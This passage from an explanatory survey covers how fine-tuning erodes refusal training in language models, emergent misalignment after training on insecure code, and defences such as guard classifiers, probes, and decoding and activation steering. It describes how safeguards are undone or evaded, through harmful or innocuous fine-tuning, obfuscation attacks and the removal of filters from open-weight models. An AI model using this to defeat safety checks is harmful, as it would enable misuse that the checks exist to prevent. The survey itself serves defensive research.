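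In controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with its predecessor o3, OpenAI found better safety on dual-use prompts, less severe remaining failures, and substantially more helpful answers. The GPT-5 comparison is less informative because the two models differ in much besides their safety training. A reward on the finished answer does at least apply to the text after its opening words, where refusal training tends to weaken.

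## How later fine-tuning brings harmful behaviour back

Companies often fine-tune safety-trained models on their own data, for example to answer customers or write code in a house style. This can undo much of a model's refusal behaviour, even when the new data contains nothing harmful.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how fine-tuning affects the safety of Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let its customers fine-tune. They trained the models separately on up to 100 openly harmful examples, ten innocent-looking examples they had designed to weaken refusal, and popular instruction data sets with no harmful purpose. They then gave each model the harmful instructions in HEx-PHI and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers rated 5 before and after fine-tuning.

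| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Innocent-looking examples (worst run) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Harmless data did much less damage than harmful data, but it may be the harder problem for a company that sells fine-tuning. A filter on customers' data will find nothing harmful in it, and customers have no reason to suspect that training on ordinary questions has made their chatbot less safe. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those where refusal weakened most.

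Newer open-weight models have the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them and found that fine-tuning on harmless data still raised harmfulness with little loss of ability. Under deliberate attack, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 while keeping at least 90% of its score on a knowledge test. The 21 included a version of Llama 3 hardened with circuit breakers.

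### The elasticity argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models have *elasticity*, a tendency to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when further training disturbs them. Their argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, which is one bit when p is 1/2 and ten bits when p is 1/1,024. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as compressing the training data better.

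They represent each data set as a tree whose branches are possible next tokens, each with a probability. A model of limited size can learn the tree only down to a certain depth. If it trains on pretraining data D₁, alignment data D₂ and later fine-tuning data D₃ together, the probability at each branch is an average weighted by size:

p = (|D₁|·p₁ + |D₂|·p₂ + |D₃|·p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

The largest data set dominates this average. Ji and colleagues then derive how the model's fit to D₁ and D₂ changes as D₃ grows:

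dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with l = |D₃| / |D₂| and k = |D₁| / |D₂|

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are normalised measures of how well the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The result means that when k is very large and l is very small, the fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the two data sets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

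Suppose that pretraining used 1,000,000 documents, alignment 1,000 examples and later fine-tuning 100, so that k is 1,000 and l is 0.1. Suppose also that the constant factor is 1 and that fine-tuning raises the average loss on pretraining text by 0.0002 bits per token. The average loss on alignment data then rises by 0.2 bits per token. Over 20 tokens, these increases add up to 0.004 bits and 4 bits, so a passage of pretraining text becomes 0.3% less likely, while a refusal of the same length becomes 16 times less likely.

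The derivation makes the strong assumptions that the data sets are independent and that the probabilities in their trees follow Pareto distributions (a heavy-tailed family) with identical parameters. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the main limitation of their theory. A more doubtful assumption is that the model trains once on all the data pooled. If a million pretraining passages opened with a harmful request and 1% of them went on to a refusal, while all of 1,000 alignment examples did, the pooled refusal rate would be 11,000 / 1,001,000, or 1.1%. The model would hardly refuse even before any later fine-tuning. These numbers are extreme, but safety training works in practice partly because it comes after pretraining, and the theorem does not account for that order.

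The signs are also inconsistent. Ji and colleagues define the normalised rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a rise should mean better compression, but they interpret a rise as worse compression. The theorem is safer to use as an intuition about relative size than as a forecast.

Ji and colleagues tested the prediction that, if models resist alignment, moving a model back towards its earlier behaviour should be easier than moving it forward. They trained three Llama base models on instruction, truthfulness or safety data, saved a snapshot after each third of the training, and then trained each snapshot on the answers of another. Moving backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although on safety data the gap was sometimes as small as 0.0007. However, the two directions used different training text, and answers from earlier snapshots may simply be easier to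 learn.

The other prediction was *rebound*, meaning that a model with more alignment training should lose its alignment faster. The researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but their scores fell faster and levelled off lower. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text. The pattern also held when models were trained on positive film reviews and then negative ones, or the reverse, so it is not specific to safety.

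Some decline was inevitable because the unsafe answers taught the opposite of the safe ones. The levelling-off supports reversion more specifically, but Ji and colleagues tracked scores and did not measure how close the models had come to their pretrained versions. The experiment also does not cover the case that worries ordinary customers, in which the new data has nothing to do with safety.

### Is the knowledge of harm lost?

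Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves a model's knowledge of harm in place but damages the link between that knowledge and refusal. *Routing* is their term for the computation near the output that determines whether an internal representation of harm leads to a refusal or an answer.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each as released and after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. All the parameters of each version were then fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples. Attack success rate (ASR) was measured on HEx-PHI, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was one check on general ability.

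| Model | ASR before | ASR after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama + 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama + 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen + 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen + 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7 | 68.7 |

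Fine-tuning on Dolly gave similar results, and the ASR of a Llama model safety-trained with DPO rose from 0% to 67%. Guo and colleagues also selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Fine-tuning on these still raised Llama's ASR to between 53% and 71%, so a few unusual examples can't be the whole cause. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which is fair for Qwen. Llama, however, lost about 14 to 16 points on MMLU, which suggests fairly broad damage.

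To locate the damage, researchers estimated the Fisher matrix, which measures how much a model's output changes when its parameters change slightly. A small step of size a in one of the matrix's main directions shifts the output by a KL divergence of about ½λa², where λ is the curvature in that direction, so even a tiny step can matter when λ is large. The leading directions accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, against 27% for science questions, so refusal depends more on a few directions. After fine-tuning, the top curvature in the output part of the last MLP block rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

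The rise in curvature may be an effect of the damage rather than its cause. The estimate uses gradients on refusals, and a model has small gradients on text it already predicts well. Safety training makes refusals more probable, which would explain why the curvature first fell about a hundredfold. Fine-tuning makes them less probable, so the curvature should rise again whatever caused the damage.

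More direct evidence comes from the logit lens, a technique that shows which words each layer's internal state would produce if it went straight to the output. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but that for compliance grew earlier and ended higher. When Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, they restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal. This result is weak evidence of where the damage lies, because the final state almost completely determines the next token. Copying it would restore the refusal even if the damage lay much earlier.

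Refusal also came back quickly. Retraining on ten safety examples returned the ASR to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with an apology, without any retraining, cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with the most safety training and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 examples. The apology result is weak evidence that knowledge of harm survives fine-tuning, because even base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. The fast retraining is better evidence, though testing the same ten examples on a base model would be a useful control.

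### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the new data, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which models that Betley and colleagues trained on code with security flaws gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. Secure code did not have this effect, nor did insecure code presented as teaching material. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that such models can still refuse direct harmful requests, so the effect differs from a simple loss of refusal.

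The effect is real but less general than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models that also have more than 200 billion parameters.

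### Forgetting, reversion or a broken link

Researchers have offered many reasons for the loss of safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists elasticity beside shallow alignment and similarity between the fine-tuning and safety data. Three broad explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Other abilities | Knowledge of harm | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
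| Forgetting | Decline too, especially recent ones | Fades | Smaller updates and reminders |
| Reversion to pretraining | Those from pretraining hold up | Returns to the base model's level | More safety data or cleaner pretraining data |
| Broken link to refusal | Mostly hold up | Survives | A few examples of refusal |

Forgetting probably explains part of the drop in Llama's refusals, since its knowledge score fell too. It doesn't explain the results with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. After LoRA training on 5,000 harmless examples, the Llama version with the most safety training still scored 63 on MMLU, but its ASR had risen from 0% to 31%.

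Reversion fits the levelling-off that Ji and colleagues saw, but data size has a much weaker effect than their spring analogy suggests. Under that analogy, forty times as much safety training should make safe behaviour about forty times as resistant to change. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, that increase lowered the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning from 85.7% to 59.6% for Llama and from 72.4% to 67.5% for Qwen. The comparison is rough because ASR is not a compression rate, but these figures don't appear to show a fortyfold difference.

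Strictly speaking, reversion also requires pretraining data that contains harmful behaviour for the model to return to. But in *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful text from a small synthetic pretraining set, and the model still gave harmful answers 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning.

Reversion to the pretrained model's behaviour explains emergent misalignment even less well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misaligned models usually scored differently from the pretrained model, although there were some signs of a positive correlation. Schreiber and Goldstein saw emergent misalignment in one of two training runs for each of two base models, which had no safety post-training to lose.

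A small amount of harmless fine-tuning is best described as breaking the link between a model's representation of harm and its refusals, mainly because refusal returns after so few examples. This account is compatible with a weaker form of reversion to the base model. A base model may also represent harm without reliably refusing, so a safety-trained model that loses the link would behave much like its base model. With longer or more aggressive training, forgetting adds to the damage. The evidence comes from two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the account holds for the largest models.

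### Defences during fine-tuning

The simplest defence is to mix refusals into the new data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 31.8% of the time after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Adding 250 to 1,000 safety examples to the data lowered this to between 19.7% and 22.1%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. Using more than 250 examples made little difference.

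Limiting how training changes the parameters works better, at least on small data sets. Guo and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA and with adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which favours solutions where small parameter changes have little effect. The table shows the ASR for the versions with 10,000 safety examples, all of which started at 0%.

| Model | Harmless examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | ASAM | LoRA |
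|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 100 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama | 5,000 | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen | 100 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen | 5,000 | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

LoRA preserved safety best in every row of the table, but its advantage shrank as the fine-tuning data grew. The most alarming results in this literature come from fine-tuning all of a model's parameters, so they overstate the risk for customers who use LoRA on a small data set.

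Developers can also add a penalty to the training loss that limits how far the model moves from its safe behaviour. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) adjusts the strength of this penalty during training. Ordinary fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of five models above 96%. A fixed penalty gave partial protection, while the adaptive one kept rates close to their starting level and reduced harmful answers on other benchmarks. The method's developers ran these tests themselves, and such results often shrink when others repeat them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on defences against tampering often claim resistance to thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

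Stopping fine-tuning early may be enough to avoid emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided it this way in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of performance on the coding task, because the model had usually learned the task before its other answers got worse.

Other defences remove risky examples from the fine-tuning data, which *DataShield* (2026) contrasts with protecting the parameters. This is hard, since even the examples that Guo and colleagues selected for low conflict raised the ASR above 50%. Defences are also difficult to compare across papers because, as *GradShield* (2026) points out, small choices in the evaluation can greatly change the measured safety after fine-tuning.

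All these measures need the cooperation of whoever runs the training, so the developer of an open-weight model has to build protection in before release. Hossain and colleagues tested seven methods for doing this on three models. Four left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two instruction-tuned models. Two others severely reduced the Llama models' general ability and still did not prevent the attacks. Tuning two of the defences helped against a weakened attack, in one case cutting harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. When the same attack was run at full strength, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82.

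## Filters and steering applied when the model is used

A company that runs its model as a service can also use guard classifiers or steer the model's output. These measures apply to every request, so even low error rates and small costs add up.

### How a guard classifier works

A guard classifier starts from a written policy on what counts as harmful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-weight guard whose policy covers eight kinds of unsafe content, including violence, self-harm and copyright violations, plus prompts that try to override a model's instructions. It rates content as safe, unsafe or "controversial", a label for cases where reasonable policies differ. Anthropic's guards, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), have a much narrower target. Their "constitution" for chemical weapons permits explanations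 of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

Developers then turn the policy into labelled examples. Zhao and colleagues collected more than 1.19 million prompts and answers, some labelled by people and others generated by models. They paired unsafe prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard would not learn to react to the word "make". Chat models rarely write unsafe answers, so they used base models to generate many of these. Sharma and colleagues used a model without safety training to write questions and answers for each part of the constitution. They then translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known attacks.

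The trained guard produces a score, and the developers choose the threshold at which it acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while raising false refusals by at most half a percentage point on one set of ordinary conversations, with looser limits on two other sets. Qwen3Guard leaves part of this choice to the operator, who can select a strict mode that treats controversial content as unsafe or a loose mode that treats it as safe.

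The guard checks the prompt first. If the prompt passes, the model starts to answer and a second check monitors the output as it is written. Most chatbots show their answers as they write them, so a guard that waits for the complete text would act too late. After every token, the output classifier in Anthropic's system estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once that estimate crosses a threshold.

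Training a streaming guard is harder because most data sets label a whole answer as unsafe without marking where the harm begins. Zhao and colleagues cut off each unsafe answer after every token and had several models continue it. They marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a judge model also found the fragment itself unsafe. In use, the guard raises a flag only when two consecutive tokens look harmful. On 813 test answers, its first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had chosen nearly 86% of the time. Harm was harder to detect in answers that included the model's reasoning, where the guard caught it within the first 128 tokens in about two-thirds of cases.

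Streaming lowers the average F1 of Qwen3Guard by around two points. Guards designed for complete answers can lose more. In *ADTGuard* (2026), the F1 of Meta's Llama Guard 4 on one test fell from 0.92 on full responses to 0.85 on streamed ones. As a compromise, *SentGuard* (2026) checks each finished sentence, which gives the guard more context than single tokens do.

Once an answer is flagged, the system can refuse, cut the answer off, pass the case to a better classifier, or go back and try again. Zhao and colleagues tested the last option on Qwen3-4B with a system that buffers 40 tokens and allows up to five retries. The share of safe answers to adversarial prompts rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and a judge model's quality score rose from 50.0 to 66.4. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. Even a simple cut-off can fail, as in Anthropic's tests, where a software error let participants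 receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### Block rates, false refusals and cost

Sharma and colleagues paid outside testers up to $15,000 to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack strategy that works on most harmful questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. No reported attack got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

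A second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It blocked 95% of automated attacks of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and compute use rose by 23.7%. This version is far more practical than the prototype, but the human testers had attacked only the prototype.

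The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses much less computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the separate prompt and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which judges an answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. To save computation, they then ran a small classifier on every exchange and a larger one only on the exchanges the small one flagged.

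Their final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the protected model's activations:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations from all layers at the current token, w and b are learned weights, σ is the logistic function and p is the estimated probability of harm. The model has already computed h to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. In the final system, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system judged those exchanges by a weighted average of both scores.

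The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
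| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence for the savings is convincing, but the claim that the final system is the most robust is based on very few vulnerabilities. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, the last would still have so few of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

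*ADTGuard* also uses the protected model's activations, adding a detection module with 15.6 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. It reports results competitive with separate guard models of 4 to 12 billion parameters.

How general-purpose guards compare depends heavily on policy. On seven sets of English prompts, Zhao and colleagues report an average F1 of 90.0 for their largest Qwen3Guard, 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. Qwen3Guard has a strict and a loose mode, and its average uses whichever scored better on each set. The strict mode scored 91.4 on a set with a strict policy but 68.8 on a more permissive one, where the loose mode scored 81.3. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0, so an operator with a fixed policy can expect a score closer to 86. On model answers, the choice of mode matters little and Qwen3Guard leads clearly, with 83.6 in strict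 mode against 79.9 for the next-best guard.

### When harmful requests are rare

An accurate filter can still block mostly harmless requests when harmful ones are rare. If 1,000 of a service's million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
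| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 blocks are correct, or 8.7%. In general, if r is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, then:

share of blocks that are correct = c·r / (c·r + f·(1 − r))

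When harmful requests are rare, the share of blocks that are correct depends far more on the false-block rate than on the share of harmful requests caught. For half of this filter's blocks to be correct, its false-block rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%. Catching every harmful request would only raise the share of correct blocks from 8.7% to 9.1%.

Benchmarks can hide this problem because they contain many harmful examples. On a test set where half the requests were harmful, 99% of the requests the same filter blocked would be harmful, and its F1 would be 0.97. On the traffic in the table, its F1 is 0.16. *SentGuard* reports that its guard detects 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false-positive rate of 7.41%. A guard with that false-positive rate would block about 74,000 harmless requests in the example. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic,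 since safety benchmarks include many borderline cases, but it would need to be far lower to avoid this problem.

Anthropic's newest system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 500 requests in a million. Its policy covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and requests for help with these are presumably much rarer than one in a thousand. A broader policy would make such a low refusal rate harder to achieve. If 1,000 requests in a million were harmful under the policy, for example, a system that refused only 500 would miss at least half of them.

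A false alarm also does less damage when it leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Suppose a second filter with the same error rates checks the 10,940 flagged requests, and its errors are independent of the first filter's. It would flag about 903 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so 90% of the blocked requests would be harmful. Together, the filters would let through about 98 harmful requests, instead of the 50 missed by the first filter alone. Real filters are unlikely to make fully independent errors, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

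### Changing the next-token probabilities

Developers can also change how the model writes its answer. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, known as a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. DExperts, a method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts the logits with two smaller models, one fine-tuned on non-toxic text and the other on toxic text:

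z′ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is the main model's logit vector, z⁺ is the non-toxic model's, z⁻ is the toxic model's, and α sets the strength of the change. Suppose the main model gives an insult and a neutral word a logit of 2 each, so they are equally likely. The non-toxic model gives the insult 1 and the toxic model gives it 3, while both give the neutral word 2. With α = 1, the insult's logit falls to 2 + (1 − 3) = 0 and the neutral word's stays at 2. If these were the only two options, the probability of the insult would drop from 50% to 12%.

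Comparing two models helps preserve fluency, because a word to which both assign the same probability keeps its original score, but it requires running two extra models for every token. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) uses a single extra model to score how toxic each candidate continuation would be. SafeBeam instead uses a harmfulness tag that the main model learned in pretraining.

Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, mix the models one step earlier, in the last hidden state before the logits:

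h′ = α·A·h_T + (1 − α)·h_B

Here h_B is the main model's hidden state, and h_T is the hidden state of a small three-layer "calibration" model trained on safe text. The matrix A translates between the two models' representations, and α was 0.1. The table gives results for four fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B on the 1,199 most provocative RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
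|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored chat | 41.59 | 41.07 | 4.62 | 4.65 |
| GTL-Delta | 39.15 | 38.56 | 5.64 | 6.18 |
| Medical | 46.18 | 46.17 | 5.20 | 5.16 |
| Finance | 41.87 | 38.59 | 7.05 | 7.39 |

The case for this method is weak. Toxicity fell by 3.3 points in the finance model, by about half a point in two others, and by 0.01 in the medical model. Tian and colleagues argue that these averages understate the improvement in individual outputs, and they give two examples. In both, the adjusted model continued the prompt with "up the upcoming re-election", although one prompt was a string of insults unrelated to an election. Perplexity can miss phrases like this, which are fluent but make no sense in context.

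### Steering activations

A common recipe for activation steering is to run the model on toxic and neutral prompts, average its activations at a layer for each group, and take the difference as a toxic direction. Subtracting part of that direction during generation should make toxic output less likely:

v = μ_toxic − μ_neutral

h′ = h − α·v

In these equations, μ_toxic and μ_neutral are the average activations, h is the current activation and α is the strength of the steering. If h is (3, 1), v is (2, 0) and α is 0.5, the new activation is (2, 1), with a smaller component along the toxic direction and the other component unchanged. In a real model, v probably captures more than toxicity, because toxic and neutral prompts may also differ in subject, length or formality. Subtracting v reduces these features too. Choosing prompt pairs with the same meaning but a different tone makes v more specific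 to toxicity.

Beniwal and Singh used the same difference in averages to select layers and then scaled down each selected layer's entire output. Their strongest setting multiplies the output by 1 − s, where s is between 0 and 1, and a milder setting multiplies it by 1 − s/2. An adaptive version weakens a layer more if a few neurons account for most of the difference between toxic and neutral prompts. Scaling is simple and easy to reverse, but it weakens everything the layer contributes, whereas subtracting a direction affects only part of it.

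Steering can work well in small models. For example, Lee and colleagues nearly halved GPT-2's toxicity by subtracting their toxicity probe's direction from the model's activations. Some research also finds that models are easier to steer away from toxic text if they saw more of it during pretraining.

### Adjusting the input embeddings

A language model first converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reduce toxicity by making small changes to these embeddings for each prompt. Their method, TIDE, generates a continuation and scores its toxicity. If the score is 0.5 or more, TIDE adds random noise to the embeddings several times, generates a new continuation each time, and estimates which changes lower the score:

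g = (1/N) · Σᵢ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] · Uᵢ

X′ = X − η · g / ‖g‖

X is the prompt's embeddings, and Φ(X) is the toxicity score of the continuation they produce. Each Uᵢ is a set of random numbers, μ sets the amount of noise, N is the number of noisy trials (8 or 16) and η is the step size. The update moves X away from Uᵢ if adding Uᵢ raises toxicity, and towards Uᵢ if adding it lowers toxicity. TIDE repeats this until the score falls below 0.5, for up to ten rounds. In the tests, the altered embeddings still decoded to exactly the original prompt.

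Saglam and Kalogerias compared TIDE with other methods, including DeStein and Toxification Reversal, which are two forms of activation steering. They tested the methods on GPT-2 Large, again using the 1,199 most provocative prompts. They generated three continuations for each prompt and scored them with the Perspective API.

| Method | Average of the highest toxicity scores | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
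|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 32.1% | 6.63 |
| RAD, medium strength | 0.159 | 6.6% | 6.25 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 6.2% | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

The methods that reduced toxicity most also raised perplexity, and DeStein more than doubled it. TIDE has the best balance between the two in the table, but it has an unfair advantage because its stopping rule uses the same Perspective scores that are used to evaluate it. A method that keeps trying until the score drops below the threshold for "toxic" is almost guaranteed a toxicity rate near zero.

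Saglam and Kalogerias therefore rescored the continuations with Detoxify and compared TIDE with versions of RAD at similar perplexity. On Qwen3-4B, TIDE's average maximum toxicity was still much lower than RAD's (0.091 against 0.237). The gap was much smaller on GPT-2 Large (0.114 against 0.121) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.123 against 0.127). TIDE is still at least as good as RAD on this test, but the 0.3% in the table overstates its advantage.

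The low sampling temperature also affected the comparison, probably to the disadvantage of DExperts. At this temperature, a model almost always chooses its most probable token, so modest changes to the probabilities have little effect. At a higher temperature, TIDE cut the average maximum toxicity of GPT-2 Large from 0.912 to 0.324, while perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98.

TIDE needs no training, but it needs a toxicity classifier for every request, and Perspective will soon close. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took an average of 9 seconds per prompt to produce continuations of only 20 tokens, compared with 1 second for RAD. Half the prompts took 3.25 seconds or less, but a few difficult ones raised the average. TIDE also has to generate a continuation before scoring it, so it cannot simply show the user each token as the model writes it. In its present form, it looks better suited to short texts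 where a delay is acceptable than to a chatbot.

### Easy to update, easy to remove

Operators can change these methods without retraining the main model, which is their main practical strength. If a new kind of misuse appears, developers can add it to a guard's policy, generate examples and train a new classifier. They can also set different thresholds for different products. A service for children might block controversial content, while one for professional chemists might allow more technical questions. With steering, they can change α for each request.

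Guards make errors on text unlike their training data. On a multilingual version of RealToxicityPrompts, the guard WildGuard scored an F1 of 93.9 on English prompts and 17.3 on Arabic ones. Zhao and colleagues warn that Qwen3Guard may also miss harmful text that has been paraphrased or obfuscated, and may wrongly flag some cultural or linguistic groups more often than others.

However, evading a filter can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two obfuscation attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. Someone who needs correct technical instructions might therefore get past the filter and still receive a poor answer. The drop varied a lot between the two attacks, so other attacks may well reduce accuracy less.

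The choice of filter also involves a trade-off between compute and flexibility. Probes use very little compute, but each one depends on the internal states of a particular model, as *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out. A new model needs a new probe, and a company that rents a closed model from another provider usually can't see its activations. A separate guard can protect any model and can check a prompt before the main model processes it, but it requires running another network.

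Anyone running an open-weight model can leave out the guard or set the steering strength to zero. This takes no retraining and hardly any skill, so filters give developers of open-weight models almost no protection against deliberate misuse.

### Do the layers fail together?

Adding a filter to a safety-trained model helps most when the filter catches the requests that the model would wrongly answer:

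P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter misses, given that the model fails)

Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests and a filter misses 5%. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of harmful requests get through both. With the same individual failure rates, 5% get through if the model answers every request the filter misses, and none get through if it refuses all of them.

A filter and the model it protects may fail on the same inputs because they learned from similar data or follow policies with the same gap. Qwen3Guard is built on Qwen models, and other Qwen models labelled much of its training data, so it may make some of the same mistakes they do. Attackers make shared failures more likely by searching for prompts that defeat both systems. But a filter has a different task from the model because it doesn't have to be helpful. An output filter also sees the finished text, which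 may be obviously harmful even when the request was not.

Sharma and colleagues measured the combined effect of safety training and classifiers on a sample of prompts from their human testers. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% with it. Adding a prompt classifier to the safety-trained model lowered the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The initial 16% is low probably because many testers had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. The testers had also designed their prompts to beat the filters, which makes the improvement more impressive.

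Cunningham and colleagues found that, on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, the scores of a probe and an external classifier were less closely correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the external classifier also reduced successful attacks much more than combining the two external classifiers. They chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, but equal weights worked almost as well. Using different sources of information thus seems to matter more than the number of filters.

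A probe reads the protected model's own activations, and it might still work after fine-tuning has stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Guo and colleagues propose that the model still represents these requests as harmful. If so, a probe could detect the harm and block the answer. But fine-tuning might also shift the activations enough to make an old probe unreliable, so developers would need to test it again after each change to the model.

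Extra layers also add false refusals. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they block 1% if their errors coincide completely, 1.99% if the errors are independent, and 2% if they never overlap. Combining filters with different weaknesses therefore catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, unless the operator raises the filters' thresholds or blocks only requests that both filters flag.

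## Removing harmful text from the pretraining data

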